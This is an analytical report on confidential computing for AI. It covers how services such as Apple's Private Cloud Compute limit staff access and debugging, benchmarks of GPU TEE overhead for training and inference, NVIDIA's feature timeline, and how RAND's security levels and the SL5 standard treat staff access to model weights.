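An iPhone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute (PCC) when the request needs a larger model than the phone can run. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the service, describes the privacy risks Apple wanted to avoid. Administrators of an ordinary cloud service can usually open a shell on any server during an outage. An administrator who backs up a failing server may accidentally copy users' data, and someone troubleshooting a load balancer may record thousands of requests.

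Apple left remote shells, interactive debuggers and the usual monitoring tools out of its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers. The servers also have no general logging system. They release only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance, after several layers of review. A program called splunkloggingd filters the logs on each server, and Apple has published its source code.

Engineers can't widen this access in an emergency. A security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list of approved programs, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. If engineers need another reading during an outage, they have to add it in a new release.

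Restarting a server also destroys evidence. Each server encrypts its data volume with random keys that change at every restart, so nobody can read what a crashed server had saved there. In an ordinary service, engineers could set the crashed server aside and examine its disk.

PCC can tolerate losing this evidence because its requests don't depend on one another. Each device encrypts its request for a small group of servers, so if one is down, another can presumably handle the request. The operators can restart or remove a faulty server without knowing what went wrong.

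If they do need to know, they can try to reproduce the fault elsewhere. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs almost the same software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can change the software, attach a debugger and send requests to demonstration models. Apple released these tools for outsiders, but its own engineers could debug the same way, using invented requests. Live servers may allow some debugging too. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, records that in July 2026 Apple's security guide had a chapter on "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities".

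*PCC*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published soon after the announcement, says that Apple was giving up some ability to monitor its servers, and possibly some reliability, in return for privacy. Trail of Bits expected most of the permitted metrics to cover server health. Such metrics would not reveal data drift, in which users' requests gradually become less like the model's training data and its answers get worse.

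### How outsiders can check Apple's claims

Only Apple approves PCC's software, but it can't replace that software secretly. Apple records a measurement of every release in a public log that it can't alter without detection, and a user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested software appears in the log. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. It pays for reports of flaws, from $50,000 for an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration error to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code. Apple's annual assurance report, *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), covers the system that prepares PCC servers for use.

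Outsiders can still learn only part of what the service does. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, note that Apple publishes only some of the source code. Nobody outside the company can compile that code and confirm that it produces the published programs. They also found that the live service behaved differently from the code. In the source, a PCC server checks the signature on a credential that shows the device may use the service. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the live servers still accepted the credential. They reported the flaw to Apple, which clarified its documentation but didn't turn the check on.

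This flaw shows that reading the source code isn't enough to know how a live system behaves, which matters to anyone who must approve a training program based on its code. The flaw doesn't let anyone read another user's request.

Even with a complete copy of the software, a reviewer would still have to check what data it keeps. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small imitation of PCC with two versions of a photo-processing program. Both versions were on the approved list, passed the same attestation checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs, but one also kept a gradient of about 48 kilobytes for each photograph. From each gradient, Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel image that the program had used, with almost no error. They didn't test Apple's servers and don't claim that Apple keeps such data.

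Attestation correctly identified each version in this experiment, but a device could have refused the dishonest one only if somebody had read the code and removed that version from the list. A laboratory that excluded its staff from a training run would depend just as heavily on its reviewers.

### The move to NVIDIA GPUs

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Intel processors with TDX. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as Blackwells. The B200 study found that GPU tracing turns itself off on that generation.

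According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the ban on privileged access did not change when PCC expanded to machines owned by Google. Apple still approves all PCC software, and it doesn't rely on the TEE alone to keep Google's administrators out. Everything from the firmware to the host's operating system has to be open to inspection and closed to administrators, so the two companies built an open-source version of the host software. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports on a talk in which Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, ranked cloud AI services on four levels. Only the highest level includes defences against sophisticated side channels and tampering with hardware before delivery.

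The extension shows that two large companies were willing to run a service on NVIDIA GPUs without a shell or the usual profilers. It is weaker evidence of how well they cope when something breaks, because Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026 and neither announcement gives figures for outages or repair times.

### Google, Meta and Amazon

Google's Private AI Compute also handles tasks that are too demanding for a phone, but it runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google states that only attested programs run on the service's trusted machines and that administrators can't access those machines. The TPU platform has no shell access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

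Google paid the security firm NCC Group to review the design and then selected components (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). The review is relevant to debugging because it examined whether the system's settings could expose private data in an exported crash dump. It also examined whether administrators could get in and which outgoing messages the access rules allowed. NCC Group reported that its coverage of some components, including the crash dumps, was limited, so the review can't rule out a leak there.

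NCC Group found a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' IP addresses. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use it to identify a user. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users makes the timing hard to interpret.

Meta built Private Processing to let WhatsApp users summarize messages and get writing suggestions without showing the messages to Meta. It uses confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Meta allows no remote shell, even from the host machine. An outside company keeps a record of the approved software versions, and users' devices check that record.

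Amazon Web Services applies a related restriction to ordinary cloud servers. Its Nitro System, the hardware and software that run customers' virtual machines, has no login for Amazon's staff. They can maintain a server only through a fixed set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customers' data, and Amazon logs and audits every command. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. This is host exclusion, since customers can still open a shell in their own virtual machines.

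| Service | What may leave the machine | Who approves the software | How outsiders can check | Staff access in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | Answers to users; logs and metrics specified in advance | Apple | Public log, published software, research tools | No shell or added software |
| Google Private AI Compute | Answers to users; messages that the outgoing rules allow | Google | NCC Group's review | No administrative access to running programs |
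| Meta Private Processing | Answers to users; restricted logs | Meta | Record of versions kept by an outside company | No remote shell |
| AWS Nitro | Whatever the customer sends out; readings about the server | Amazon for the Nitro System, the customer for the virtual machine | Design documents and NCC Group's review | Audited commands without access to customers' data |

The three AI services depend on the same two conditions. Their owners decide before a release what engineers will be able to see, and they can replace a failed server without finding out why it failed.

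### Emergency access without the keys

Many companies have a "break-glass" procedure, which gives staff extra access in an emergency and records its use. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, a guide for companies that host other companies' models, adapts the procedure to confidential virtual machines.

The host's operator sees processor load, memory, network connections, GPU health and firmware status. Software inside the virtual machine reports its speed, errors and GPU use, but not the requests or the weights. The model's owner decides which events this software sends out, and the operator decides whether to collect them. A separate security log records every attestation and every request for a key, including the reason for any refusal.

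In an emergency, the operator may restart or replace the virtual machine but gets no keys or shell access. NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, a system for managing software containers, also lets the operator move the work to another machine. If the operator changes any software that attestation measures, the key service stops releasing keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the changed software.

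This is guidance, not a record of a working service, but the same rule would apply to any training run that used attestation to protect its weights. An engineer who patched the training program at night could not load the latest checkpoint until a reviewer approved the patch. On 16,384 GPUs, the size of the Llama 3 run, a two-hour wait would waste about 33,000 GPU-hours.

### Anthropic's three bugs

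Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes what can happen when engineers have trouble seeing the failures they are investigating. In August and early September of that year, three bugs made some of the answers from its Claude models worse:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at first. After a routine change in load balancing, the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour.
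- A configuration error on TPU servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens look likely. Someone who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- A bug in the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, sometimes caused the most likely token to drop out when the model chose its next word.

The bugs overlapped and affected different hardware at different rates, so users' complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic's own tests didn't clearly show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

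These limits came from company policy, not from a TEE. Anthropic could have changed the policy, and its engineers could read the conversations that users sent in. In a service with staff exclusion, engineers can't gain access on the server through a policy change, although a user can still send them a copy of a bad answer. The postmortem supports the claim that restricted access slows an investigation, but it doesn't estimate the delay, and it also lists insufficiently sensitive tests as a cause.

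The compiler bug would have been hard to debug even with full access, because its effects changed with the operations that ran before and after it and with whether debugging tools were on. Engineers who restarted the same program in debug mode might not have seen the bug at all.

Anthropic's remedies included using more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the live service. Such tests need no private data, because engineers can send in questions whose answers they already know. Dittmar and colleagues tested PCC this way from outside, sending thousands of public exam questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and repeating some to check that the model hadn't changed. They found that the model sometimes got stuck in a reasoning loop on technical questions. These requests took a median of 22 seconds and returned no answer. Ordinary server metrics might have shown only that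 they were slow.

### Confidential training in use

Workshop Labs offers confidential post-training through Silo, a system it built with the confidential-computing company Tinfoil. Silo can post-train frontier-size open-weight models on a single multi-GPU machine. The original weights are public, so the secrets are the customer's data and the changes training makes to the model.

When a Silo job fails, the machine's operators can see from outside the TEE that the virtual machine has stopped and whether the hardware is healthy. They can see anything else, such as an error message or the last loss value, only if the approved software sends it out.

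Using one machine makes many failures easier to handle. Operators don't have to search thousands of servers for the one that stopped, and restarting on another machine can rule out most hardware faults. If the code is at fault, developers can run it outside the TEE with the same public model and invented data. Silo shows that confidential training can be practical on one machine, where a failed job is easy to repeat. It doesn't test whether engineers could find a faulty rank or a slow network link in a run across thousands of machines. Tinfoil's speed measurements concern a separate question, which is how much the encryption slows the work.

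Federated learning provides older examples, although its designers mainly want to protect users' data. In PAPAYA, Meta's system for training a model across many phones, a TEE helps add up the phones' updates without revealing any single one. The sum and the model then go to ordinary servers. If the model starts to behave strangely, engineers can inspect its weights, which they couldn't do in a pretraining run that denied staff access to plaintext.

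Google has taken confidential statistics further than Meta took confidential training. Google finds new words for its phone keyboard by having phones send encrypted data to a TEE, and a key service releases the decryption keys only to approved programs. Engineers receive word counts with noise added for differential privacy and can't read the individual entries. However, a program that counts words is much simpler than one that trains a language model, and they can rerun it if it fails.

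### What carries over to pretraining

Many of these mechanisms would suit a large training run. Training software could export a fixed list of readings, as PCC does, and operators could replace a machine without receiving any keys. Servers in Private AI Compute already check one another's attestations and encrypt the traffic between them, and a replacement machine in a training run could go through the same check before it joined. The key service would have to be at least as reliable as the cluster, since no machine could rejoin without it. At Lablup, an expired GPU licence kept new hardware out for hours.

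The greatest difference from training is that an inference server can discard all the data it processes. Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that Apple probably couldn't keep PCC's promise to leave no trace of users' data if it used PCC for training, because a model's weights retain information from its training data. A training run also needs its checkpoints to resume after a restart, and it couldn't decrypt them if the machines discarded their keys at every restart, as PCC servers do.

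The keys must therefore outlast any one machine, and often any one version of the training program. When engineers change the code, the new version has to open a checkpoint that the old one saved. Whoever can approve the new version could also approve one that prints the weights. Apple faces the same temptation with users' data, but it has to publish its software, so outsiders may notice a version that exposes the data. A laboratory can't publish its training code without revealing its algorithmic insights. It could publish only a measurement of each version, which would show that the code had changed but not how. To check the changes themselves, it would need reviewers it trusts to see the code, perhaps from several teams or an outside auditor.

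Code changes don't always have to stop the run. Reviewers can examine a planned improvement while the old version keeps training, and rolling back needs no new review because the old version is already approved. The key service would have to keep accepting the old version for a while, even if the new one fixed security flaws in it. Common interventions, such as choosing a checkpoint or lowering the learning rate, could be commands in the approved program, with limits on the values engineers may enter. An unexpected bug that needs new code would still idle the cluster until a reviewer approved the fix.

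Errors also last longer in training than in inference. An arithmetic error on an inference server spoils one answer, but a wrong gradient changes the weights and so affects every later step. By the time anyone notices, the last undamaged checkpoint may be thousands of steps back.

Engineers also have less to compare a training run with. They can ask a finished model a question with a known answer, but nobody knows in advance what the loss should be at step 200,000 of a new model. They can still test checkpoints on public questions or run the same calculation on two machines, as SCOUT does. A user who gets a bad answer from PCC can show Apple both the question and the answer, but in a training run with staff exclusion, nobody outside the TEE has a copy of the tensors that went wrong.

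## Benchmarks and product history: how far hardware explains the lag

These operating problems matter little unless confidential hardware can train models at a usable speed. Three groups measured the slowdown in 2025 and 2026, and NVIDIA's announcements show when each feature became available. Confidential training has been possible on a single machine with eight GPUs since April 2025, with a moderate slowdown. The hardware is a much greater obstacle to training across many machines.

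### Training on one machine

The most alarming figures come from an emulation. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied training in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and the copies sum their gradients at each step. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers that let several GPUs train inside one confidential virtual machine, so the researchers wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the gradients. They checked the emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode, and running times for language models differed by 1.3 percent on average. But the check used only one GPU, so it could not test traffic between GPUs, which is the subject of the study.

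On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The number of encryption operations explains most of this. To sum a gradient, n GPUs pass pieces of it around a ring, in n − 1 rounds of adding and n − 1 rounds of distributing the result. In each round, every GPU secures one outgoing piece and checks one incoming piece. With k separate sums per step, the researchers count

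4 × k × (n − 1)

operations. PyTorch starts a new sum whenever it has collected a certain amount of gradient, so that the GPUs can communicate while they are still computing. GPT-2-XL needs 142 sums per step, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. When the researchers collected about 400 megabytes per sum instead of 44, a step took 3.03 times as long as normal.

These figures come from an emulation and don't describe any product that NVIDIA sells. NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for Hopper, the H100's generation, leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts them with dedicated circuits at close to full speed, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum. The emulation shows why NVIDIA needed those circuits, but it is weak evidence of how much encryption slows training on current GPUs.

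The other two groups used real confidential hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compares training on the same eight B200s with confidential mode on and off. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, fine-tuned public models on eight H200s (Hopper) and eight B300s (Blackwell). They tested both full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They report that throughput, the work done per second, fell by 18 to 32 percent. The table converts these losses into step times to make all three studies comparable.

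| Study | Model and method | GPUs | Step time, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 4, emulated | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, larger sums | 4, emulated | 3.03 times |
| B200 study | 41-billion dense model, 16-bit (bf16) | 8 B200s | 1.13 times |
| B200 study | 41-billion dense model, 8-bit (FP8) | 8 B200s | 1.24 times |
| B200 study | 43-billion mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200s | 1.11 times |
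| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 8 H200s | 1.22 times |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 1.48 times |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 8 B300s | 1.27 times |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 1.42 times |

The amount of computation per step probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of real measurements. The dense model in the B200 study took about 14 seconds per step with confidential mode off. Most of that time went to arithmetic, which confidential mode barely slows. LoRA involves less arithmetic but nearly as many commands and exchanges, so the fixed delay added to each one takes up a larger share of each step. This fits Verma and Drean's results, in which LoRA lost more speed than full fine-tuning on both machines. The two groups also used different training software, and neither ran the other's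 workload.

The studies also disagree about the cause of the slowdown. The B200 study attributes the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. The H200s don't encrypt that traffic, yet they lost about as much speed as the B300s. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange between GPUs took an extra 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They suspect that NVIDIA's firmware adds a fixed set-up delay, but couldn't confirm this because the firmware is closed. On Blackwell, the GPUs also have to add up gradients themselves in confidential mode, because the switch that connects them is outside the trusted boundary and can't do it for them.

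The 24 percent penalty for 8-bit training comes from a test in which 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit training even with confidential mode off, so a laboratory with this set-up would have had no reason to train in 8-bit. A laboratory that has made 8-bit training fast could still face a high penalty, because faster arithmetic makes communication a larger share of each step.

Confidential.ai, whose employees wrote the B200 study, and Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, both sell confidential computing. They benefit if customers think the overhead is low, although both have published unflattering results. Verma and Drean ran each training test only once in each mode, so small differences between their figures may be noise.

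A 13 percent slowdown from encryption would have added about a week to the 54-day Llama 3 run. Longer repairs could easily add as much. The run had an unexpected interruption about every 186 minutes, so the delay would be the same if confidential mode lengthened each recovery by 24 minutes (13 percent of 186). On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 18 minutes, just over two extra minutes per failure would be enough, assuming that each failure stops the whole cluster.

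### Inference on the same hardware

Confidential inference can have much lower overhead, but only with suitable software. In the B200 study, a well-configured system lost 1 to 3 percent of its performance when serving a large mixture-of-experts model, while standard software lost 30 to 40 percent on other workloads. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from July 2026, reports throughput losses of 1 to 7.5 percent on B300s.

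Other tests found higher costs:

- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single H100 from Google Cloud. At a fixed rate of requests, confidential mode produced 15 percent fewer tokens per second with one model and 17 percent fewer with a larger one. The paper prints 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the confidential result.
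- Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed but lost 13 to 27 percent when serving language models. They work at Phala, another vendor of confidential computing.
- Verma and Drean measured the delay between tokens with vLLM. The delay rose by about 30 percent under heavy load and more than doubled for a single user. With software that NVIDIA had adapted, the increase was as low as 1 percent.

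Much of the avoidable loss comes from the GPU sitting idle while each token is copied back to the CPU. Developers can move the copy to a separate thread so the scheduling program can keep running. They can also record a fixed sequence of GPU operations and submit it as a single command. In a synthetic test in the B200 study, this cut the step time in confidential mode from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

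Engineers have spent more effort on such fixes for inference than for training. NVIDIA adapted two serving programs, and Verma and Drean expect future drivers to include some of the improvements. Training might benefit too, though faster commands would not speed up the exchange of large volumes of gradients between GPUs. If well-tuned systems are the fair comparison, confidential mode's overhead is roughly 10 percentage points higher for training than for inference. That difference could deter a laboratory racing competitors, but it is not a technical barrier.

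Memory creates a larger difference. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a machine with eight has 1,464. At one byte per weight, that machine can hold a model of more than a trillion parameters for inference. Full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter in the common set-up described earlier, which limits the same machine to about 91 billion parameters, before counting activations. The largest models can therefore run on one confidential machine but need many machines for full training.

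### Beyond one machine

In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read and write GPU memory directly, a feature NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks it because the card is outside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA listed the feature as incompatible in August 2025, and the B200 study found it still blocked in June 2026.

Gradients bound for another machine must go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to the second machine's processor, and on to its GPU. Each transfer between processor and GPU passes through the encrypted staging buffer at about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. The processor limits the speed because only one core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. Adding threads doesn't help, and with 16 threads the speed towards the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Another test in the same study measured 3.5 gigabytes per second, against 51.6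 with confidential mode off. Verma and Drean reached 15 gigabytes per second by using ordinary memory instead of the kind programmers normally choose for fast transfers.

A rough calculation shows what this detour could do to a large run. It assumes:

- a model of 405 billion parameters with 2-byte gradients, or 810 gigabytes in all
- 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs, for a total of 16,384
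- a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, which normally carries 50 gigabytes per second
- six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, at the speed of the dense model in the B200 study, 627 trillion operations per second per GPU
- no overlap between computing and exchanging gradients

Each GPU holds 6.3 gigabytes of gradients. To sum them around a ring, it sends about twice that amount, 12.7 gigabytes, and receives the same. The exchange normally takes 0.25 seconds. At 10 gigabytes per second it takes 1.3 seconds if both directions can run at full speed, or 2.5 seconds if they share the one core.

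| Tokens per step | Computing | Normal step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.9 s | 1.2 s | 2.2 to 3.5 s | 84 to 190% |
| 16 million | 3.8 s | 4.0 s | 5.1 to 6.3 s | 25 to 56% |
| 60 million | 14.2 s | 14.4 s | 15.5 to 16.7 s | 7 to 16% |

Batch size matters so much because the volume of gradients stays the same however many tokens the GPUs process. Overlapping communication with computation would reduce the increase, as it does in ordinary training, but blocking copies would make overlap harder. The processors would also have to encrypt the traffic again before it crossed the network, which would add overhead. So would the activations that GPUs within each copy of the model exchange between machines. Models whose experts are on different machines exchange data at every expert layer, which leaves fewer chances to hide a delay.

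None of the three training studies measured real confidential hardware across several machines, where Lee and colleagues expected encryption on the processors to become the main bottleneck. The estimate above suggests that a large run would be slower and harder to engineer, though not impossible. Inference faces the same obstacle when a service reads prompts on one machine and writes answers on another, but the service can usually avoid it by keeping each copy of the model on a single machine.

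### What became available, and when

NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, a dated list of its posts on the subject, gives the main dates for Hopper. The later dates come from release notes, press reports and cloud companies.

| Date | Step | Largest group of GPUs in one protected environment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Early access on the H100 | 1 |
| April 2024 | General release on the H100 | 1 |
| April 2025 | Protected PCIe on H100 and H200 machines, with unencrypted GPU links | 8 |
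| August 2025 | General release on the B200 | 1 |
| By March 2026 | B200 machines with encrypted GPU links | 8 |
| Second half of 2026 | Planned availability of Vera Rubin NVL72 racks | 72 |
| October 2026 | Confidential Bare Metal, for whole servers without a virtual machine | Not stated |

NVIDIA recommended the April 2025 release for training as well as inference, and said it had removed encryption from the GPU links to improve performance. Someone with physical access might therefore read the gradients passing between GPUs, although the host's software could not. A laboratory that wanted encrypted links had to wait for Blackwell. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine and called this limit temporary. A user on NVIDIA's forum later confirmed that eight B200s worked together under driver version 590. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential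 Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*, a digest of a company announcement, dates one cloud provider's deployment to March 2026.

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026. It encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat describes it as the first confidential platform to cover a whole rack. Lambda, a cloud provider, planned to offer clusters of these racks in the second half of the year. By early December, NVIDIA presented Rubin as the third generation of its confidential computing, but its product page included no training speeds or figures for how many customers used the feature. If training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, one rack could train a far larger model than an eight-GPU machine could. A run on 16,384 GPUs would still need more than 200 racks and a network between them.

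Confidential Bare Metal comes closest to what a laboratory would want for training on rented machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched it on October 21 for frontier model developers who use dedicated servers owned by other companies. According to NVIDIA, the model's owner operates and verifies the server, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This is only host exclusion, since the owner's engineers still run the machine. NVIDIA describes the product as a way to deploy models, and it is unclear whether the product lifts the block on direct network transfers.

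Large clusters lack the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which lets a confidential virtual machine verify a device, such as a GPU or network card, and then exchange data with it directly. The hardware encrypts the connection, so the data no longer has to pass through the staging buffer. If the GPU and network card both supported TDISP, the network card could again read GPU memory directly without the data leaving the trusted boundary.

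The processor, the devices, their drivers and the operating system all have to support TDISP. In June 2026, the B200 study described this support as "not yet shipping" on its system, and Verma and Drean were still waiting for it in Linux. NVIDIA's product page of December 2026 doesn't mention TDISP. At the end of 2026, a laboratory that wanted to train confidentially across many machines would therefore have to test whether its exact combination of hardware and software allowed direct transfers.

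There is less public evidence for other chips. Google's Private AI Compute shows that TPUs can work inside a trusted environment, but it isn't a training cluster for customers. Amazon's Trainium servers use the Nitro System, which provides a form of host exclusion but isn't the same as a chip that attests its own state and encrypts its links. Neither company has published training benchmarks comparable to those for NVIDIA's GPUs. A laboratory that trains on TPUs or Trainium can't use NVIDIA's confidential mode, so hardware may hold it back more than the NVIDIA dates suggest.

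### Where the hardware already sufficed

The hardware for confidential training on a single machine has been available since April 2025. Eight H200s have enough memory to fully train a model of about 70 billion parameters, not counting activations. LoRA allows much larger models, and Tinfoil worked with Workshop Labs, the company behind Silo, on post-training Kimi K2 Thinking. Hospitals, banks and AI companies could have fine-tuned models this way for more than a year and a half, but the best-known confidential services only run finished models.

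NVIDIA's own publications also focus on inference, including its performance posts of July and September 2026 and its reference design for companies that sell frontier models. The product page mentions fine-tuning and training data but gives no example of a customer pretraining a model. Vendors usually write about what customers ask for, so this suggests weak demand for confidential training, though a laboratory that used it might not disclose it.

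Difficult debugging could explain weak demand for confidential training even on a single machine, since confidential mode turns off GPU profiling there too. A simpler explanation is that a laboratory training its own model on its own machines has no outsiders to reassure, unlike a company that offers confidential inference to users who don't trust it with their messages. The laboratory may therefore decide that ordinary access controls are enough. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

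We can learn even less from them about frontier pretraining. Until 2026, NVIDIA offered no confidential environment larger than eight GPUs, and traffic between machines had to go through the processors, which was slow. Rack-scale systems have been on the market for a few months at most, while laboratories plan their clusters well in advance. Laboratories would probably have pretrained without confidential mode during these years even if debugging had been easy. If they still pretrain outside trusted environments a year or two after direct transfers between confidential machines start working, hardware will no longer be a convincing reason.

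## What laboratories and security standards say about staff access to weights

NVIDIA's release dates fit more than one explanation of why confidential training lags behind confidential inference. Security standards and laboratories' own statements provide another way to test these explanations, because they show what laboratories want from hardware makers and which drawbacks worry them.

### Three explanations and their predictions

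| Explanation | What documents should contain | How adoption should go |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hardware | Requests for features that large runs need | Confidential training spreads soon after those features work |
| The need to debug | Complaints about lost access, or exceptions for engineers | Laboratories accept host exclusion but resist staff exclusion, even on good hardware |
| Weak demand, because the laboratory owns both model and data and has no outside party to convince | Little about confidential training, and reliance on other protections | Confidential training appears first where a customer supplies private data |

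More than one explanation can be true. Workshop Labs' Silo, which trains on customers' data, fits what the weak-demand explanation predicts. Confidential inference does too, because Anthropic's design paper with Pattern Labs assumes several parties, each with something to keep confidential.

However, a laboratory that rents its machines has a reason to want host exclusion even if no customer asks for it. Weak demand is a better explanation for a laboratory that trains in its own data centre.

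### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the most widely used scale for protecting weights. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Staff access to weights | Confidential computing |
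|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs | Not required |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Relevant employees, including the full development team | Not required |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Only through restricted interfaces | Not required |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | As SL3, with a hardware cap on all outgoing data | Required "when available" |
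| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access on a completely isolated network | As SL4 |

Engineers would first notice a large difference at SL3. Even authorised staff may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three alternatives:

- Staff use functions that the security team has reviewed. For fine-tuning, a researcher could send in inputs, receive the final layer's results and send back gradients, without seeing the weights.
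- Staff run any code they like on a protected server, but a cap limits the output, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour.
- Staff work freely in an isolated room, and nobody may carry a storage device in or out.

RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally (interpretability) breaks these rules because it provides full access to the weights. Engineers could presumably still use it in the isolated room.

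Reviewed functions can leak weights if they are too flexible. RAND warns that an engineer who is allowed to choose the loss function can extract the whole model. She could, for instance, define the loss as the value of one weight and read a different weight on each run. Exporting the loss is therefore low-risk only if the loss function is fixed in the approved code.

A cap on output need not hinder people much. RAND estimates that a person can read about 100 bits per second, or 45 kilobytes an hour, so 400 kilobytes an hour would be enough for almost nine people reading without a break. The cap is more restrictive for data that machines process. In the earlier example of a 10,000-GPU cluster, 100 cluster-wide averages take up 3.5 megabytes a day and would fit under the cap, which allows 9.6 megabytes a day. Readings for each server would exceed it, at 180 megabytes a day even after rounding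 and slower reporting.

RAND also suggests giving each researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month and limiting the number of accounts to perhaps 50. This seems too generous. One researcher would need about 42 years to copy out the 500-gigabyte model in the earlier example, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only ten months. RAND's own target for total output is less than 1 percent of the weights per year.

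At SL4, the hardware cap applies to every connection that leaves the protected area. RAND's example is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, or 68 megabytes a day for the same model. The server readings would fit only if they were sent every three minutes instead of every minute, and even then they would use most of the allowance. However, the protected area can be an entire data centre, and engineers working inside it could read all the telemetry because the cap would limit only what left the building.

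SL4 is also the first level that calls for confidential computing. RAND requires a TEE that resists physical attacks, holds its own encryption key and runs only audited, signed code. RAND describes what this code should do only in the case of inference, where it decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing except the model's response. Read literally, this would forbid outputting an error code or a loss value. Other machines also have to open training checkpoints, which they couldn't do if the key never left one TEE. RAND lists training among the environments that need protection, but doesn't explain how to adapt these rules to it.

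Under SL4, changes to the code that people and programs use to access the weights must also wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have time to spot a malicious edit. If this rule covered the training program, it would delay bug fixes. When a bug had stopped a run on 16,384 GPUs, a 24-hour delay would waste about 393,000 GPU-hours.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, but the report described it as "nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024. This supports the hardware explanation for that year. The experts disagreed most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Some thought output caps could work without limiting legitimate use much, while others expected them to be ineffective and very disruptive.

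### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. Their preliminary version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and laboratories will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

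The standard places model development, training and internal use on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. This network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas for every system that needs direct access to the weights, including systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work. Only code that has passed testing and has a valid signature may run in an enclave.

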